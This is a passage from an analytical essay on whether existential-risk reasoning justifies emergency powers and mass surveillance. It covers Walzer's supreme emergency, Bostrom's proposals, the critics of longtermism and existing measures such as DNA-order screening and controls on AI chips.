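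Bostrom worries that a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, might leave no time to respond. This challenges the requirement that a threat be imminent before ordinary rules are suspended. Imminence matters mainly because a distant danger leaves time to try other things. Perhaps the test should be whether this is the last chance to act, however far off the danger is.

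That revision makes sense for a danger people understand. If astronomers could deflect an asteroid only by acting ten years before impact, they should act then. With an unknown invention, nobody can tell whether the last chance to act is now, in thirty years or already past. A government could say at any time that waiting was too risky, and could keep saying so forever, because there will always be inventions nobody has made yet.

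### Nuclear deterrence as a precedent

Walzer did accept one emergency without an end, the threat of nuclear war. "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition," he wrote. Countries deter a nuclear attack by threatening to kill millions of civilians in return. Walzer considered this threat immoral and deterrence a bad way of coping with the emergency, but he saw no other practical defence in a world of states that distrust one another. He thought people had a duty to look for a better one.

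The American Catholic bishops took a similar position in 1983. According to Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, they gave deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament. The condition proved a weak limit because it had no deadline and nobody enforced it. More than forty years later, the transition is not over, and nine countries have nuclear weapons.

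Deterrence is closer to a surveillance system on standby than to one in use. If deterrence works, nobody carries out the threat, whereas freedom tags would take away people's privacy every day. And nuclear weapons already existed when Walzer wrote, so he did not have to guess whether the danger was real.

Other frightened states can use the same reasoning. Bass's *Just and Unjust Proliferation* lists supreme emergency among the main justifications since 1945 for acquiring nuclear weapons, and finds most of those justifications badly flawed. In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron considers whether our enemies could use the argument too. If they can, it may justify nuclear weapons for every country that fears destruction.

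### Objections to the exception

Bellamy rejects the exception altogether. He argues that it contradicts Walzer's own view that civilians have a right not to be targeted, because it lets a community's survival outweigh that right, much as a utilitarian would. He also thinks that any exception weakens the most important limit on modern war. His factual objections are that Britain had considerable help in 1940 from Australia, Canada and India, and that it had better ways to fight than bombing cities. Walzer knew that bombing was not the only option and treated the case partly as a thought experiment.

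Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, replies that Walzer's exception is "tightly cabined" and consistent with the rest of his theory, which values political communities as well as individual rights. The philosopher Brian Orend, whose work Bellamy discusses, describes a supreme emergency as a tragedy in which every option is seriously wrong, and considers an absolute ban unreasonable.

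Bellamy's moral objection is less persuasive when the danger is extinction, because the people whose rights the rule protects would die too. His factual objection applies almost unchanged. If there were in fact several alternatives in the standard example of having none, people should be equally sceptical when a government says that only mass surveillance can prevent a disaster.

### Bostrom's case for a pre-emptive strike

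Bostrom once defended breaking a different rule, the one against attacking a state that has not attacked anyone. His 2002 paper recommends keeping "a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". He imagined a laboratory inventing a machine that could build almost anything atom by atom, including tiny self-copying robots able to destroy the biosphere. The robots would be much easier to build than any defence against them, and other laboratories would soon have the machine. Most states might agree to regulate it, but some might refuse.

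Bostrom wrote that other states should first put pressure on those that refused. If that failed, they would have to threaten or use force, and one powerful country might have to act without waiting for the rest of the world to agree. He said that a decision to go ahead with such technology without adequate regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", a phrase Cremer and Kemp quote. He added that the force should be no greater than necessary, and that it might be right to compensate the people of the country attacked.

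This is a firmer endorsement than anything he wrote about surveillance in 2019. He called intervention in such a case a responsibility, and he wanted the public to accept the moral argument in advance because waiting for proof of the danger could be fatal. But the recommendation depends on a technology that does not exist.

Walzer offers a way to test whether a threat justifies suspending ordinary rules. He rejects preventive war, which a state fights because a rival may become dangerous later, but he does not require a state to wait until an attack is about to begin. He requires a "sufficient threat", which means that the other state clearly intends to do harm, that it is actively preparing, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk.

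In Bostrom's example, waiting would greatly increase the risk, and the state is actively developing the machine. But the state may not want to hurt anyone and may only want cheap manufacturing. Bostrom answered that recklessness can be as dangerous as malice. He compared the state's decision to firing several nuclear missiles in random directions, and few people would say that others must put up with this because the missiles have no particular target.

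That answer is convincing in the example, where everyone knows how dangerous the machine is, but real governments would have to rely on intelligence. In 2003 the American government invaded Iraq, saying that it had weapons of mass destruction or would soon be able to make them. In his preface to the 2006 edition, Walzer pointed out that an embargo, United Nations inspections and no-fly zones had already prevented Iraq from developing such weapons. He thinks such "preventive force" short of war can be justified against a brutal regime with a record of aggression or mass murder, and that it works only if many countries share the burden.

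A mistaken strike against a suspected dangerous technology could itself lead to disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that governments are right about the danger one time in ten. When they are right, a strike averts a 20 per cent chance of extinction, but every strike has a 3 per cent chance of starting an equally deadly war. On average, a strike would then remove 2 percentage points of risk and add 3. A government that used force to stop another country from building a dangerous AI system would face the same problem.

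### The state of exception

Walzer's tests are useful only if somebody can apply them honestly during a crisis. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, thought no rule could settle the matter. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). As Astrid Séville explains in Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues' *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (2021), Schmitt believed that no law could handle an extreme emergency and that applying normal law might make things worse. In his view, a constitution could specify who decides but not what that person should do. The result is a state of exception, in which the government suspends the law in the name of necessity.

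The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben argued in *State of Exception* (2005) that suspending ordinary rules has become a normal way of governing, in which officials suspend the laws that protect people from them but still act with the force of law. One of his examples was President Bush's order of November 2001, which let the United States hold foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely and try them before military commissions. The government did not treat these people as criminal defendants or as prisoners of war, so they had the protections of neither.

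A supreme emergency without an end would look much like Agamben's description. But he was too quick to see one in Italy's first measures against Covid. In February 2020 he called them irrational and unwarranted, and by the end of the year more than 70,000 people in Italy had died of the disease.

Séville thinks Schmitt's idea fits modern liberal democracies poorly. In her view, Germany's handling of Covid shows that a country's institutions can hold up well in a crisis if their legal framework is well designed. No leader emerged who stood above the law. But in the introduction to the same collection, Heupel and colleagues write that emergency arrangements tend to become normal, and that many of today's international institutions are the legacy of earlier emergencies.

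### Treating humanity as the thing to protect

Schmitt focused on the person who decides. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed in the 1990s, explains how that person wins everyone else's consent. A leader presents an issue as a threat to survival, usually the state's, and has to persuade an audience. If the audience agrees, officials can deal with the issue outside the ordinary politics of bargaining and voting, acting quickly and often in secret. This can happen whether or not the threat is real.

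Nathan Sears, a political scientist, wanted to use this process to protect everyone. In *Existential Security* (2020), he argued that humanity faces a growing range of dangers of its own making that could end civilisation or the species. National security policy protects one state, and Sears warned that applying it to these dangers could make them worse. A nuclear arms race is one example. He proposed a policy of "existential security", which would aim to protect humankind as a whole.

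Hobson and Corry welcomed the attempt but doubted that security thinking can move beyond the state so easily. Somebody has to speak for humanity, and powerful countries might present their own interests as everyone's. Hobson and Corry also point out that people have used "humanity" and "civilisation" to exclude those they called savages. They fear that existential security might end up being the work of "a global security elite" operating through the existing international hierarchy.

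They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, a condition that might lead to harm later. This is close to Walzer's test of imminence. An emergency measure against an advancing army has a natural end when the army retreats, but a measure against everything that might one day make a catastrophe possible does not, and it can spread to almost any activity.

Hobson and Corry describe a possibility and give no case of a government using the survival of humanity in this way. Sears's later research suggests that the opposite problem is more common, with states repeatedly failing to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. According to the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, he found in his dissertation that whether states took such action depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or were rivals. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's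 failure to establish existential security*, likewise recommends repairing relations between the great powers to reduce the nuclear danger.

If Sears is right, appeals to humanity's survival have mostly failed to move governments, which respond much more readily to appeals to national survival. The main risk of abuse may therefore come from a government that talks about saving humanity while it competes with a rival.

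### The stomp reflex

In a 2021 article for the BBC, Kemp described a "stomp reflex" in governments, in which politicians "tend to reach for more power" during a crisis (extract in CSER's *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, 2021). Cremer and Kemp call existential risk the perfect excuse for this, because greater fear makes stronger powers easier to justify. They add that governments misjudge how people behave in disasters. They read the research as showing that mass panic is a myth but panic among leaders is a real danger.

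Their first example is the Patriot Act, which they say underpins American surveillance, most notably PRISM, a programme that collected data from internet companies. The NSA did use the Patriot Act to collect telephone records, but PRISM relied mainly on a law that Congress passed in 2008, almost seven years after the September 11 attacks. That law came too late to be a reflexive response to the attacks, though it fits their broader claim that emergency measures become permanent.

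Their next example is nuclear weapons. Missiles could arrive within half an hour, too soon for Congress to vote, so the American president alone can order a nuclear strike. Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. The scholar Elaine Scarry calls this system a "thermonuclear monarchy".

The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began partly as a restraint on the army. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express approval. When missiles are already on their way, the shortage of time is a reason to let one person decide. But the president may also start a nuclear war without asking anyone when no attack is under way, so a real emergency has been used to justify a much wider power than it requires.

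Fear of nuclear war also led to unprecedented secrecy in the American military and intelligence agencies. Cremer and Kemp doubt that this did much to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The Soviet case supports them, because spies had passed Moscow the design of the bomb before the Second World War ended. But secrecy may have delayed other countries' weapons programs, though nobody knows by how much.

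Their most recent example is the pandemic. In early May 2020, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency at the same time. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) confirm in *This time is different?* that this was a record. The number is weak evidence of abuse, since the virus was a real emergency almost everywhere.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali) examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke their own constitutions more often than democracies did, and unlawful emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that constitutions with more permissive emergency rules raised the risk. A democratic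 government is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, especially when the public is frightened and the danger is real.

### Do emergency powers save lives?

Cremer and Kemp also say there is evidence that emergency powers make disasters deadlier. They cite a 2018 working paper by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who later published the study as *Emergencies* (2022).

The study covers natural disasters from 1990 to 2011, with up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries, each for one country in one year. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored every constitution from 0 to 1 according to whether it lets the government dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media in an emergency. They then looked at whether more people died where governments had more of these powers, controlling for the number of people the disasters affected, population, income, type of government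 and other differences.

They found that more powers went with more deaths. Their equation predicts the natural logarithm of the number of people killed, and the coefficient on the index of powers is 0.807. One standard deviation on the index is 0.183, so a country that scores one standard deviation higher than another would have

*e*^(0.807 × 0.183) ≈ 1.16

times as many deaths, or about 16 per cent more. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to about 29 per cent. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the result.

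The index measures the powers a constitution permits, whereas Cremer and Kemp write that deaths rose with the number of emergency provisions "used by an executive". The link between powers and deaths was not significantly different when a government had declared an emergency. That is hard to explain if the powers themselves cause deaths, since a government normally has to declare an emergency to get them. But the estimates for declared emergencies are imprecise, and some governments may take such powers without a declaration. In a popular account for Verfassungsblog (2020), the researchers wrote that calling a state of emergency is connected with more deaths, but the published paper does not show this.

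Constitutions seldom change, so the study mostly compares different countries. Places where leaders can suspend rights may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt officials, and the study's controls may not fully account for these differences. Bjørnskov and Voigt do rule out the simple explanation that disaster-prone countries give their governments more power, since they found almost no relationship between the two.

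Floods and earthquakes also differ from terrorist attacks. Suspending the right to privacy cannot stop a flood, but it might help the police find someone with a deadly pathogen. The study is a good reason not to assume that stronger powers save lives, but it is weak evidence about how such powers would work against people trying to destroy civilisation.

### Emergency powers with legal limits

About 70 per cent of countries had explicit emergency rules in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War, and about 90 per cent have had them since 2000, according to Voigt's *Contracting for Catastrophe* (2021). The rules also now cover more kinds of event. Defenders of these powers accept that governments misuse them, and want to limit them by law.

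In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar rejects the idea that moral rules apply in normal times but not in exceptional ones. She argues that a government always has duties to keep people safe and to respect their rights, though an emergency changes how much weight each duty carries. A right still exists when a government overrides it, so officials must justify their actions and answer for them afterwards. On this view, a threat to humanity's survival could justify unusual measures, but the government would always have to explain them.

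The Roman Republic had an early version of such limits. In a crisis, a consul named someone else as dictator for a particular task, and the dictator had to give up the office within six months. This worked for about three centuries. Sulla and Julius Caesar later held the office without the time limit, and the Republic fell. Cremer and Kemp count its fall as evidence of the danger of emergency powers. But this history also suggests that the limits mattered, since the worst abuses came after powerful men had removed them.

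*Derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights* (Greene, 2020) defended legal limits at the start of the Covid pandemic by arguing that governments should use Article 15 of the Convention for lockdowns. This article lets a state set aside some of its obligations during a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must notify the Council of Europe and may take only the measures that the situation strictly requires. If governments impose a lockdown without using Article 15, they are claiming that the measure fits within ordinary human rights law, and people may come to accept it as ordinary.

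Defenders of bounded emergency powers differ over the details, but a system that took their concerns seriously would need roughly these limits:

- The person who uses the powers does not have the final say on whether there is an emergency.
- The powers expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them.
- The legislature, the courts and the press keep working.
- Each measure has to be necessary against the particular danger, and no harsher than it needs to be.
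- Some acts, such as torture, are never lawful.
- Officials have to account for their decisions afterwards.

A response to a pandemic or an approaching asteroid could meet all of these conditions. It would be hard to set an expiry date for surveillance that guards against unknown inventions, because that danger has no end. A legislature could keep renewing the powers, but renewal easily becomes routine. American presidents have renewed the national emergency declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis every year for more than four decades.

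Protection that has to be permanent belongs in ordinary law. Governments already license nuclear power stations and inspect dangerous laboratories without suspending anyone's rights. Legislators can amend such rules, courts can strike them down, and voters can remove the people who made them. A government that wants to avoid those checks should have to show that a particular danger is close and that no milder measure would stop it, which it cannot do for an invention that nobody has made.

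## Does longtermism license totalitarian control, as its popular critics say?

Popular critics of longtermism say the view removes the usual limits on emergency powers. They argue that if the future might hold trillions of lives, even a remote danger to it could outweigh any harm a state did to people alive today. This reasoning does support totalitarian control for someone who judges acts only by their expected value and believes that such control would make extinction less likely. Longtermists who reject either premise can reject the conclusion. Bostrom's 2019 paper, which critics often cite on surveillance, does not depend on this argument.

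### The charge from the left

Torres made the charge in two magazine essays in 2021, one for Current Affairs and one for Aeon. The Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, first compares lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty with benefiting 0.00000000001 per cent of the 10²³ people who might live if humanity settled the surrounding galaxies. That percentage comes to ten billion people, so a longtermist who considers only the number of people helped should choose them. Torres then imagines a political leader who thinks this way about a future paradise with 10⁵⁸ simulated inhabitants, and asks, "would any means be off-limits?"

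Both essays draw on the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who illustrated the worry with a hypothetical case in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). The head of the CIA tells the American president that a lunatic in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who he is or where in the country he is. Häggström feared that a president who took Bostrom's arithmetic seriously might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

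Peter Singer's warning carries particular weight because, as a utilitarian, he agrees that consequences determine what is right. In *The hinge of history*, Singer (2021) credited Torres with pointing out that a focus on existential risk can shrink every other problem "to almost nothing" and supply a rationale for almost anything that improves the odds of survival. Like Cremer and Kemp, he compared this to Stalin's use of Marx, and he added the Nazis' goal of a thousand-year Reich. He wrote that he was not suggesting any present supporter of these ideas would condone atrocities; his warning is about what a later regime might do with them.

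Torres later extended the criticism to a group of movements that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru named TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements hope that technology will transform humanity, and their memberships overlap. In a 2024 paper, presented on the page *The TESCREAL Bundle* by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, Torres and Gebru trace the race to build artificial general intelligence back to the eugenics movement. They argue that the race harms marginalised groups and centralises power, while its leaders talk about safety and the benefit of humanity.

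Torres and Gebru's complaint about centralised power mainly concerns the companies that build AI, rather than mass surveillance by a state. Other writers have attributed the charge of authoritarianism to them. Morris, in *What is TESCREALism*, reports that they consider the implications of TESCREAL "predictably authoritarian".

The TESCREAL acronym is a poor tool for proving this charge, because a critic has to show which belief leads to which conclusion. As Ozy Brennan objects in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Torres tends to treat anyone who holds one of the seven views it covers as holding them all. An effective altruist may worry about advanced AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan grants that the concept can help outsiders follow conversations with unstated premises.

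Torres gave the magazine Farsight a more concrete example. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war. Torres explained the reasoning this way. A nuclear war might kill five billion people, but the other three billion could rebuild and perhaps create a utopia, whereas AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's drastic proposal does not need longtermism, since anyone sure that AI would kill all eight billion people now alive would also prefer a war that killed five billion.

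### The charge from the right

Libertarians usually worry less about longtermist calculations than about the surveillance system itself. In 2012 William Binney, a former NSA official, warned that the United States was close to a "turnkey totalitarian state". Bostrom saw the same danger in a surveillance system on standby. On this view, the builders' motives hardly matter because they will not always control the system.

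The investor Peter Thiel frames the warning in religious terms. According to Fortune (2026), he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025, repeated them near the Vatican in March 2026, and has co-written two essays on the subject for the Catholic-leaning journal First Things. Recordings of the San Francisco lectures leaked. The Nerd Reich checked transcripts against the audio for *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.’*, and several news organisations obtained their own transcripts.

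According to Arc's report on the tapes, Thiel expects the Antichrist to arrive as a one-world government. He thinks the modern Antichrist will win power by promising safety from science, whereas people once imagined a mad scientist. *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the EA Forum, reconstructs the economic side of his case. In this reconstruction, Thiel argues that people fight over a fixed pool of resources when there is no growth, and that AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future. Restricting AI would therefore sacrifice growth, so he concludes that people should accept somewhat more technological risk than they now do.

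In his second lecture, quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), Thiel calls Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". The claim about stopping science is wrong about Bostrom, who rejected a general halt to technology. The claim about world government is closer, because he gave a reason to favour much stronger global governance, though he reached no overall verdict on it.

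*Reason* magazine finds the attack on one-worldism unmistakably libertarian and connects it with *Crisis and Leviathan*, the economic historian Robert Higgs's 1987 book about how governments grow in emergencies and never fully shrink back. That argument is about how people exploit fear, and it doesn't depend on counting future lives.

The obvious reply to Thiel is that he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and police forces. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist might find Palantir's technology useful. This doesn't refute Thiel's argument, because someone who sells such software can still be right about the danger of tyranny, but it shows how much the argument leaves out. A national government with excellent surveillance software could become a tyranny without any world government, and it could use fear of terrorism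 as effectively as fear of extinction.

Thiel is also an odd person to make this accusation. He once funded the work of the AI critic he now attacks, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. He gave the keynote address at the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit, and in 2021 Torres listed him among the powerful men who shared the longtermists' relaxed view of climate change.

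### From a vast future to unlimited means

Torres, Häggström and Singer all fear that someone will reason roughly like this:

1. The future could contain so many good lives that losing it would be far worse than any harm to people alive today.
2. Even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction is therefore worth more than billions of present lives.
3. People ought to do whatever has the highest expected value, whoever gets hurt.
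4. Totalitarian control would reduce the risk of extinction.
5. Therefore totalitarian control is justified.

Most of the quotations in Torres's essays concern the first two steps, and longtermists have written startling things about those. The conclusion also depends on the third and fourth steps, which a longtermist can reject. Thiel's warning involves a shorter argument, in which people accept a world government because they fear for their own lives. That argument doesn't depend on the number of future people.

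### How large is the number?

Bostrom's 2013 paper contains two calculations. The modest one supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for a century, that makes

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom gave the same figure.

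The second calculation assumes that most future minds run on computers. Bostrom put the potential at no less than 10⁵⁴ years of life, which he converted to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right and considered a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The expected gain is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10³⁰ lives.

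Bostrom wrote that a tiny reduction in existential risk was worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives. That figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. *Help me understand this expected value calculation* redoes the sum and finds the same discrepancy. Torres repeated Bostrom's result in Current Affairs and also misreported his 10⁵⁴ life-years as 10⁵⁴ conscious beings.

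The mistake doesn't affect Bostrom's argument, which is a reason to be wary of the argument. If an answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing what anyone should do, the calculation is no longer sensitive to evidence about the size of the future.

The estimate that cutting this century's extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point saves a hundred million lives depends on the risk in later centuries. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If the chance of extinction stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to last only about six more centuries after surviving this one. With ten billion people in each, the future would hold about 60 billion lives, and the same cut in risk would save an expected 600 of them.

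The enormous numbers therefore depend on the assumption that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall close to zero and stay there. Singer quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who believed this and called our time "the hinge of history". Parfit may have been right. But if surveillance is what would bring the later risk down, as a supporter might argue, it would have to continue for as long as the danger did, and the case for it would face the problem of permanent tyranny.

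### Which acts reduce the risk?

Häggström's example shows how the fourth step can fail. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, a modest estimate, then removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, it saves about 8,000. The result therefore depends on counting future people, as the critics say.

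But the president has left out the effects of the attack. Destroying a large country in the middle of Europe with nuclear weapons could start a wider war, or put so much soot into the atmosphere that harvests failed around the world. If this raised the chance of extinction by even one in a million, it would cancel the whole benefit, and the president would have killed more than 80 million people for nothing. Few people would put the added risk that low, so someone who applied the arithmetic consistently would refuse to attack.

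Large stakes make a policy's side effects more important, as well as its intended effects. A programme of total control could drive dangerous research into secret laboratories, set rival states against each other or outlast the danger that prompted it. Justifying the programme would require estimates precise enough to show that its benefits outweigh these harms, and nobody can estimate the results of a new form of government that precisely.

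The same uncertainty means the argument can support almost any course of action. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a new AI regulator will grow into a world tyranny as bad as extinction. By the same calculation, preventing the regulator is worth as much as saving ten billion lives, and any means of preventing it looks justified. Thiel has not argued this. But the critics have found a real weakness, because a person who trusts such calculations can use them to excuse extreme measures against whatever they already fear.

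To reduce the danger, Singer advises choosing means that also help people alive now and in the near future, such as education and poverty relief, which will have done good even if this century turns out not to be decisive. The Prindle Institute (2022) uses the same idea to answer the charge of fanaticism, arguing that for many people the best way to improve the distant future may be to build a more just society today. Better air filters would pass Singer's test, since they prevent ordinary illness as well as pandemics, and a compulsory camera around the neck would probably fail it. The test does not help when benefiting people now conflicts with protecting the distant future.

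### Can longtermists accept moral limits?

The third step is a moral principle that many longtermists reject. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that calculations that justify harm by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best results. Greaves and MacAskill limited their argument about what people ought to do to choices that involve no serious moral constraint, such as where to give money. In *The Precipice*, Ord warned readers not to feel entitled to do whatever it takes.

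Torres acknowledged in Current Affairs that some longtermists had proposed constraints, but thought the theory itself still conflicted with them. Torres made this argument most clearly in *A Harmful Idea*, a line-by-line answer to Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute who had defended longtermism. The dispute concerned a passage in which the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may do more for the future than saving one in a poor country. Balwit replied that other things are not equal, and that Beckstead had given thousands of dollars to the poor as a graduate student. Torres answered that a theory implying that people should kill babies would have gone wrong even if practical considerations always weighed against doing it.

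This is a good objection to anyone whose limits are only practical. Ord's stated reason for acting with integrity was that one person's misconduct could stain the whole cause, and that reason doesn't apply if nobody will find out. A strict utilitarian can sensibly warn that people who think they have found an exception are nearly always mistaken, but must still concede that a genuine exception would be right. Singer has the same problem, because a utilitarian who prefers means that help people now must also give up that preference if enough is at stake.

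The objection is much weaker against a longtermist who believes in rights. A person can think that a cure for cancer would be enormously valuable and also that doctors must not experiment on patients without consent. The second belief does not come from the first, and nobody calls it an evasion. Longtermism, as a claim about value, likewise leaves open what people may do to bring about good outcomes.

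The many people who think rights give way when the stakes are high enough face a harder problem. Suppose a government may imprison innocent people only if doing so saves at least a million lives in expectation. If all 10¹⁶ future lives count, cutting extinction risk by one in ten billion meets this condition, so the right not to be imprisoned protects nobody. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the cut has to be at least one in 8,000, which is much harder to achieve.

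An example in *A Harmful Idea* supports counting people who would be killed but not people who would never be born. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy makes a device that will prevent a million people from being born in a thousand years. A theory that simply adds up happiness treats the losses as equal, so if it allowed the police to torture Joey to find the bomb, it would also allow them to torture Suzy. Torres thinks torturing Suzy would plainly be wrong, whether or not torturing Joey would be.

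Many readers will agree, and so can a longtermist. They could hold both that an unborn person's happiness makes the future better and that only the prospect of people being killed can ever override someone's rights. The number of possible lives would then not override everything else. This view would still permit harsh measures against a large and well-understood risk to people who will otherwise exist, as most moral views do.

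### How accurately do the critics quote?

Balwit mainly complained that Torres cut qualifications out of quotations. Torres replied that the criticism was aimed at a view rather than a man, and that Balwit was defending her own employer. The second point is true but irrelevant, since anyone can compare the quotations with the originals.

| Critic's statement | What Bostrom wrote | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
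| Reducing existential risk is "priority number one, two, three and four" (Torres, Current Affairs) | The sentence begins "For standard utilitarians" | Real words, with a condition missing |
| The collapse of civilisation would be "a small misstep for mankind" (Torres, Current Affairs) | The next sentence suggests regarding both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad" | Real words, with a softening remark missing |
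| Pre-emptive violence should remain an option (Torres, Current Affairs) | The 2002 paper recommends readiness for it as a last resort | Accurate |
| Global surveillance should remain an option for realising "our potential" (Torres, Current Affairs) | The 2019 paper gives a reason for surveillance, based on disasters that could fall far short of extinction | Right about the option, wrong about the reason |
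| Bostrom argues "for world government to stop science" (Thiel, in Reason) | He gave a reason for stronger global governance and rejected a general halt | Exaggerated on government, wrong on science |

The most serious omission is "For standard utilitarians", because without those words a statement about what one moral theory implies reads as a statement of Bostrom's own priorities. Torres replies that this theory drives most of the case for longtermism anyway. That would justify criticising the theory, but Current Affairs presented the line to its readers as part of "Bostrom's longtermist framework", without saying that it was conditional. Torres has a better answer about the "small misstep", which is that Bostrom's kinder sentence has little influence on the rest of his work. That work consistently treats extinction as far worse than disasters that humanity could survive.

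Some defenders accept part of the criticism. Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, thinks that many of the points against Bostrom "strike true" but that newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, escape them. *Remarks about longtermism*, another reply on the EA Forum, contends that Torres mistakes one strand, a technological utopianism that some early longtermists overemphasised, for the whole view. Both replies are fair about the hope of filling galaxies with simulated people. They do less to answer the worry about unlimited means, since the modest figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which requires no space travel or computer simulation, was enough to justify the president's decision in Häggström's example.

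The error about surveillance matters most to the charge of totalitarianism. Torres linked Bostrom's 2019 paper about freedom tags to his arithmetic about future lives, as though the arithmetic were the reason for the surveillance. But anyone convinced by the paper could give up longtermism and still have the same reason to want the surveillance.

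## Has existential risk reasoning led to surveillance or coercion in practice?

No government is publicly known to have cited the vulnerable world hypothesis as a reason to watch its own people. Where fear of extinction has influenced policy, the result has mostly been rules and proposals about dangerous materials and machines. The harshest proposals, which concern artificial intelligence, would let governments imprison developers or bomb data centres. Their supporters openly appeal to human survival, but none of these proposals has become law.

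All of these measures would monitor far fewer people than the High-tech Panopticon:

| Measure | What it monitors | Who enforces it | Is extinction the stated reason? | Who comes under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Orders and customers | Suppliers, under government guidance | No, mainly bioterrorism | People who order DNA |
| American controls on AI chips | Advanced chips | The Commerce Department | No, mainly China's military | Makers and buyers of the chips |
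| Treaty to halt advanced AI (proposed) | Chips, training runs and some research | Governments, by force if necessary | Yes | Owners of advanced chips, and AI researchers |
| American ban on superintelligence (proposed) | AI systems | A new federal agency and the courts | Yes, among other reasons | AI developers and funders, and anyone with a banned system |
| Limits on large AI developers (proposed) | Companies and their models | A government agency and outside evaluators | Partly | A small number of companies |

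### Screening orders for DNA

In 2006 the *Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA by mail order and had it delivered to a London home. Laboratories buy DNA in much the same way, by sending a company the sequence they want made. Under a screening system, software first compares the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, and they can refuse the order.

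A group of large DNA suppliers agreed on common checks in 2009, and the American government issued voluntary guidance a year later. In April 2024 the White House science office published a framework that would require federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders. The shortest sequence that suppliers must check was also due to fall from 200 DNA letters to 50, which would make it harder to split a dangerous order into harmless-looking pieces. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework.

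These checks resemble the partial protection that Bostrom recommended in 2019, but the suppliers started them a decade before his paper. Governments feared that terrorists would obtain a pathogen, and that fear did not depend on a theory of extinction. People worried about existential risk have contributed in other ways, notably with money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement, has funded work on screening.

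A supplier learns what its customers order and where they work, which is a small intrusion. The intrusion would grow if cheap desktop machines could make long pieces of DNA, because the check would then have to happen inside a machine in someone's laboratory or garage. Bostrom's plan would avoid this by restricting who could buy the machines.

### Tracking chips

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so governments can regulate AI by controlling hardware. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, an advanced chip released in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Reaching the threshold therefore takes

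10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds

of work by one chip, or almost 800 years. About 3,200 chips could do it in three months. An inspector can find a building that holds 3,200 chips without looking inside anyone's home.

That advantage may not last. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, after ten years about three chips could do the same work in the same three months. Rules that began with data centres would have to either extend to small offices and homes or prevent people from discovering the better methods.

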